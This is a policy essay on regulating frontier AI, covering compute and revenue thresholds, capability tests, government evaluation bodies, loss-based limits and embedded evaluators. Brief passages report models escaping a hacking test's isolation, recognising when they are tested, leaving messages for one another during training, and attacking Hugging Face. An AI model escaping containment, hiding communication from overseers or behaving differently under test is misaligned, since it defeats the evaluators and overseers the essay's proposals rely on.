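Patel and Han's largest runs used a ten-millionth of the compute at California's threshold, and gains at that scale may not match gains at the frontier. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A gain measured at 10^26 operations may also shrink when a developer uses it at 10^24, so the sixfold calculation could exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up.

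Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler recognised this conflict in 2024. They considered "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations to account for better algorithms, and judged it a better guide to risk but much harder to measure.

A threshold that moves with the industry would limit how many models are covered but might miss dangerous ones. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed share of each year's models, based on several measures instead of compute alone. Under either rule, a model that could help someone make a weapon might escape coverage simply because bigger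 models had appeared. In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, the legislature found that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### The $100 million test

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a new model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

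In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, about one eighteenth of the bill's threshold. In January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on many tests of reasoning.

That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it understates what DeepSeek spent to develop the model. But a law that counts only the cost of training would exclude most of that spending too. Even without the cost test, V3 would have fallen below California's compute threshold. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × units of text. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion units, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's.

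The version of the bill in LegiScan's *Bill Text* would have required a new state division to issue regulations revising a definition by January 2027 and every year after that. DeepSeek's models appeared about two years before the first deadline.

### How the alternatives would fail

| Test | What it could miss | Whom it could burden needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of compute | Efficient models below the line | Developers of large but harmless models |
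| Capability threshold | Abilities that nobody tests for | Developers who must test weak models |
| Line set by an agency | Models that appear between updates | Companies that planned around the old line |
| Size or spending of the developer | A powerful model from a small company | Large companies with harmless models |

A capability threshold measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does. A model that can plan a serious cyberattack is dangerous however little compute its developer used. But a capability test has to be designed around a particular ability, so it covers only models that pose a specific kind of threat, as in the American cyber framework of June 2026. Developers also can't get the result until a model is at least partly trained, when there may already be a dangerous model to steal. Capability tests are more useful for choosing precautions once a company is under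 supervision.

Letting an agency set the threshold would make it quicker to correct. The main risks are that officials neglect the task or use it to favour certain companies. A legislature could reduce both risks by requiring a public review every six months and limiting each year's change to a factor of ten, enough to keep up with sixfold gains. It could also let companies that had already begun training rely on the old threshold for a few months. Suitable criteria already exist in California's code, where Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* includes a preference for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. These criteria currently guide only the Department of Technology's recommendations.

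In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed attaching duties to the developer. The law would select companies by their own characteristics, such as their spending on AI research and development, and would cover their conduct as a whole. LawAI's proposed amendment to California's reporting rules also attaches the duty to the developer. To solve the problem that Kaplan's disclosure revealed, the amendment would also have to cover the developer's models below 10^26.

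Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that trains an efficient model has usually run many experiments first, and those don't count towards the model's total. Its overall spending may therefore show that it is a frontier developer even when no single training run does. According to Reason Foundation, a Michigan bill combines the two measures, covering any company that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. DeepSeek's V3 would just have met the second threshold, but its final training run alone would not have met the first.

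Developer-based rules could still miss a small company that builds on published research or modifies a powerful model released by someone else. Requiring developers to meet additional conditions leaves out even more of them. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed initiative, lists signs of size such as a valuation above $10 billion or more than 500 AI staff. The Legislative Analyst's Office explains that a company would also need a model above a capability threshold set by a new commission. The act would therefore not cover a small company with a dangerous model, and it might not cover a large company whose model poses an unfamiliar danger, because that model could fall below the capability threshold.

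### What a fixed number is good for

A fixed compute threshold has faults, but companies can easily tell whether it covers them. A start-up that can afford 500 chips for three months can calculate that it will stay far below 10^26 operations, and it doesn't need a lawyer to interpret "dangerous capability". Officials also can't change the result because they dislike the company.

Small companies value this because compliance has fixed costs. Suppose the paperwork and tests cost $2 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators added a revenue test of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups, and later raised it to $500 million. Governor Newsom says the state's baseline standards in the recommendations he released in November 2026 would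 apply to "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would include small ones.

A revenue test protects small companies more directly than a high compute line does, because it still works when a small company trains an efficient model. A legislature could therefore lower the compute line and require only a short notice and incident reports from small developers above it. Large developers would file the same notices and reports for all their models, however little compute each one used, and capability tests would determine which developers needed more expensive precautions. An agency would still need a power like the Commission's to designate individual models, because a small company could build a dangerous model below any compute line.

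## Government evaluation of AI models when tests go out of date

A compute threshold can identify models that deserve a closer look, but someone then has to find out what those models can do. Several governments have set up bodies to test them. The tests can go out of date within months, so a body's ability to deal with a new danger depends largely on what it has besides its current tests.

| Layer | What it includes | What has to change when an unfamiliar danger appears |
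|---|---|---|
| Access | Permission to examine models, ideally before release | Little, unless the permission covers only certain dangers |
| Staff | People who design tests and interpret results | The body may need a new kind of specialist |
| Software | Tools that run tests, score answers and keep records | Little, if the danger can show itself in a test session |
| Tests | Questions, practice tasks and marking rules | Somebody has to write new ones |

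A body that keeps the first three layers can replace its tests. A body with excellent tests and no access can't use them.

### How the British institute runs a test

Before it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the UK's AI Safety Institute described the access its staff need in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. They want a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and permission to give the model extra training. Without this access, they might mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it.

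None of these requests depends on a particular danger, but companies can refuse all of them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that no law established the institute, that companies can stop cooperating at any time, and that the institute can't make them change or hold back a model.

The institute writes its tests with Inspect, a software framework that it built and released for anyone to use. One common kind of test is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model has to break into a practice computer:

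1. The author of the test hides a short code, the flag, on the practice computer and records the correct answer.
2. Inspect starts an isolated copy of that computer and sends the model its instructions and a list of tools.
3. The model asks to run a command. Inspect runs it and returns the output.
4. The exchange continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.
5. Inspect compares the answer with the flag and saves a record of every step.

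Staff can run the same challenge on another company's model by changing a setting. To test knowledge of chemistry, they can replace the practice computer with written questions and have a second model mark the answers using rules that experts wrote. Inspect stays the same, like the thin waist of the hourglass model, with many AI models below it and many tests above.

Inspect still needs a task and a way to score it, and some harms would be hard to fit into a test session, such as a chatbot deepening a lonely person's delusions over several months. The isolation around a test can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test in July 2026, so a careless testing body could cause the kind of incident it is supposed to prevent.

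Most of the tests target specific threats. The institute's staff map the steps by which an ability could lead to harm, then write tests for those steps. Their priorities have included chemical and biological misuse, hacking, manipulation, autonomous behaviour and weak safeguards. They found that results varied greatly between fields of hacking, so a poor score in one field is weak evidence of a poor score in another.

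Time before a release is short, so the institute begins with automated tests that take a few days. If the results are worrying or surprising, it spends one or two weeks on manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks on testing by experts or trials with human volunteers. The institute says it doesn't know how often the quick tests miss something. If the quick tests flagged 80 percent of models with a dangerous ability, and the later tests confirmed 90 percent of those, the whole process would catch 72 percent. It would probably catch almost none if none of the quick tests covered the ability.

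The institute also runs some tests without a specific threat in mind. An expert gives the model a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and sees how far it gets. This may reveal something nobody had listed, but it takes so much staff time that the experts can try only a few goals.

### How tests expire

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, was useful for about five years. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9 percent, when the exam came out in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

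ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, went out of date in about eight months. Frontier models scored under 1 percent when it launched in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

The model was the same, so the difference of almost 30 points came from the setup. A government tester who used only the standard setup would have underestimated what the model could do, and a determined criminal would look for a better setup. The British institute tries different instructions, tools and extra training to bring out a model's full ability, but says it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to have found the upper limit.

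Tests can also become unreliable before models master them. In February 2026, OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the answer checks that OpenAI examined rejected correct repairs. Keeping questions secret slows their leakage into training data, which is one reason the British institute wants companies to promise not to log its tests.

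Models also increasingly recognise when they are in a test, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

If a model fails an easy biology exam, it probably can't help much with a weapon. Once every new model passes, the exam can't separate harmless models from dangerous ones, and testers need a harder test. The institute gives partial credit on difficult tasks so that its staff can see when a model is approaching a dangerous ability.

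If a testing body needs 40 working tests and each lasts ten months, its staff must write four new ones a month. If each test lasts only five months, they must write eight a month, or the body will cover only half as much. A government therefore gets more lasting value from people who can write tests than from any collection of tests it buys.

### Measures that cover many abilities

Researchers can make a measure last longer by combining many tests. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the paper by Ho and colleagues that also estimated the efficiency of algorithms. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that can place models on one scale even if they took different tests. In its basic form, the method assumes that

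expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability grows. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

If a = 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 88 percent on a test of difficulty 130 and 12 percent on a test of difficulty 170. If its capability rises to 160, the first score goes up by only 7 points, to 95 percent, while the second more than doubles, to 27 percent. Old tests keep the scale comparable with earlier results, while new ones measure recent progress. The index can therefore remain useful after any single test goes out of date, if people keep adding harder ones.

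Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the best score rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. Progress on a separate measure from METR, based on the length of tasks models can complete, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

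Pretraining loss is a broad measure that needs no exam questions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 3/4 would have a loss of 0.29. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

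In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 of the company's models. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and stay within each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

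Such a limit would catch some models that a compute threshold misses. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A better training method lowers a model's loss with the same amount of compute.

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to relying on loss alone. The first is that loss reveals nothing about what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists these examples:

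| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch's, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

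Kaplan also objects that developers can shift their loss by changing how they train a model or format the evaluation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and look weaker than it was. Companies' figures are also hard to compare because each company measures loss on its own code.

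His last objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would do some good as part of a larger set of measures.

Kaplan would track overall capability along with two more specific things, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That combination is sensible because officials who saw only that OpenAI's loss was falling seven times as fast would know that something had changed, but not whether they needed a biologist or a network engineer. Pachocki listed the gap between loss and "actionable evaluations" as a weakness of his proposal. Broad measures are more useful for deciding when to test more closely.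 The British institute has suggested testing a model again whenever it beats the previous best on general benchmarks, even during training.

### What specific tests add

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that rules for general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The only features that all uses of a model share are technical ones, such as its size, and these are poor predictors of any particular harm. Copyright, fraud and biological weapons each have their own experts, laws and attitudes to risk.

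A good specific test draws on that expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 5 of 50 succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate from 10 to 30 percent. That figure could be used directly in Anterola and colleagues' formula for added harm. A company can also commit in advance to stronger safeguards if the rate rises that much, whereas it can't tell from a ten-point rise on a capability index what it should do.

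Wang and colleagues doubt that even careful tests of a model can predict harm, because other companies adapt it and people use it in different settings. They would mostly regulate how people use models instead. This approach would work well for software that screens job applicants, but it would have done less about the models that attacked Hugging Face, one of which OpenAI did not intend to release.

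### Objections to testing as a way to regulate

Rost notes that tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, because they can count centrifuges without having to match the capabilities of what they inspect. The British institute accepts much of this criticism and says the science is too young for it to certify a model as safe. If a government announced that its experts had tested a model, the public could still believe the model had been certified as safe.

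Some campaigners who want to halt frontier development think testing is harmful. They say it lets companies continue until somebody else proves a danger, when companies should have to prove safety first. They also say that testers who need a company's permission to see its models will avoid offending it, and that a worrying result achieves nothing unless a law requires a response. When the US government forced a model off the market in June 2026, it was reacting to research from Amazon rather than a warning from its own testing centre.

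Supporters reply that legislators can't require tests nobody knows how to run. They point to drug regulation, where Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration much stronger powers in 1962, after a public outcry and decades of groundwork. Their argument is a good reason to build the staff and software early, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the burden of proof. A legislature could shift that burden to companies by making them submit evidence of safety and having the same testers check it.

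### Evaluators inside the companies

A testing body usually sees a nearly finished model for a few weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants outsiders to work inside the companies. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) makes "embedded evaluators" one of five principles for a future law. He says every frontier company should have to give them "roughly employee-like access" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The evaluators would check whether the company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described.

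This design is general because the evaluators wouldn't need a test for each danger. An evaluator with an employee's access might notice that agents in a training run were leaving messages for one another, read the logs and ask an engineer about it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach found such messages too, but only after the attack, and within limits that OpenAI had set. Embedded evaluators could start earlier and follow the evidence further. They would still mainly see what happened inside the company, so a regulator would need incident reports to learn about harm that appeared only among users.

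Secrecy is one of the main problems. The evaluators would see unreleased models and trade secrets, and each additional person with access could leak them. The British institute handles this risk by using code names and restricting information to staff who need it. A company might also demand a confidentiality agreement so strict that an evaluator could not warn anyone outside. A law could guarantee evaluators the right to take safety concerns to a regulator despite such an agreement. Evaluators also need to keep the details of their tests secret, since a company that learned them could train its models to pass.

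The independence of embedded evaluators may be harder to protect. After sharing an office with a team for a year, they may come to see its problems the way its members do, and some will hope for a job there. The field is already small. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apollo, which evaluates AI models, has announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI. Joint research is normal and often useful, but it could leave evaluators reporting on their own collaborators. A public body could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on the industry and move them to another company every year or two, though with each move they would lose some of the inside knowledge that makes the arrangement valuable.

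The arrangement is voluntary so far. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. A company that can end the arrangement at any time has the same leverage over its evaluators as it has over the British institute.

Amodei would also make independent testing compulsory and let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, whether the company planned to release it or only use it internally. He wants a defined procedure so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports these powers but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk is so undeveloped. Without some power to block models, though, an evaluator who found something alarming would have to rely on the company to act on it.

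### The American centre's remit and money

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The US testing centre, now CAISSI for short, was renamed after that order. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated in September 2026, describes the institute's work in this field as research, testing, standards and good practice. This remit is general and does not list dangers.

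The centre's staff and leadership have been unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director took over as acting head. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. While the results stay secret, outsiders can't judge how good the tests are or tell when they have gone out of date.

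In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Some people argue that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. Closer ties could also shift its work towards cybersecurity, which was already the focus of the June framework.

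A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee advanced it in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A legal basis would make the centre harder to close or neglect, though not necessarily more independent of the White House.

The centre receives $10 million a year. Suppose it embedded four evaluators in each of five companies, and each evaluator cost $500,000 a year in salary, security and support. The 20 evaluators would use up the entire $10 million, leaving nothing for writing new tests.
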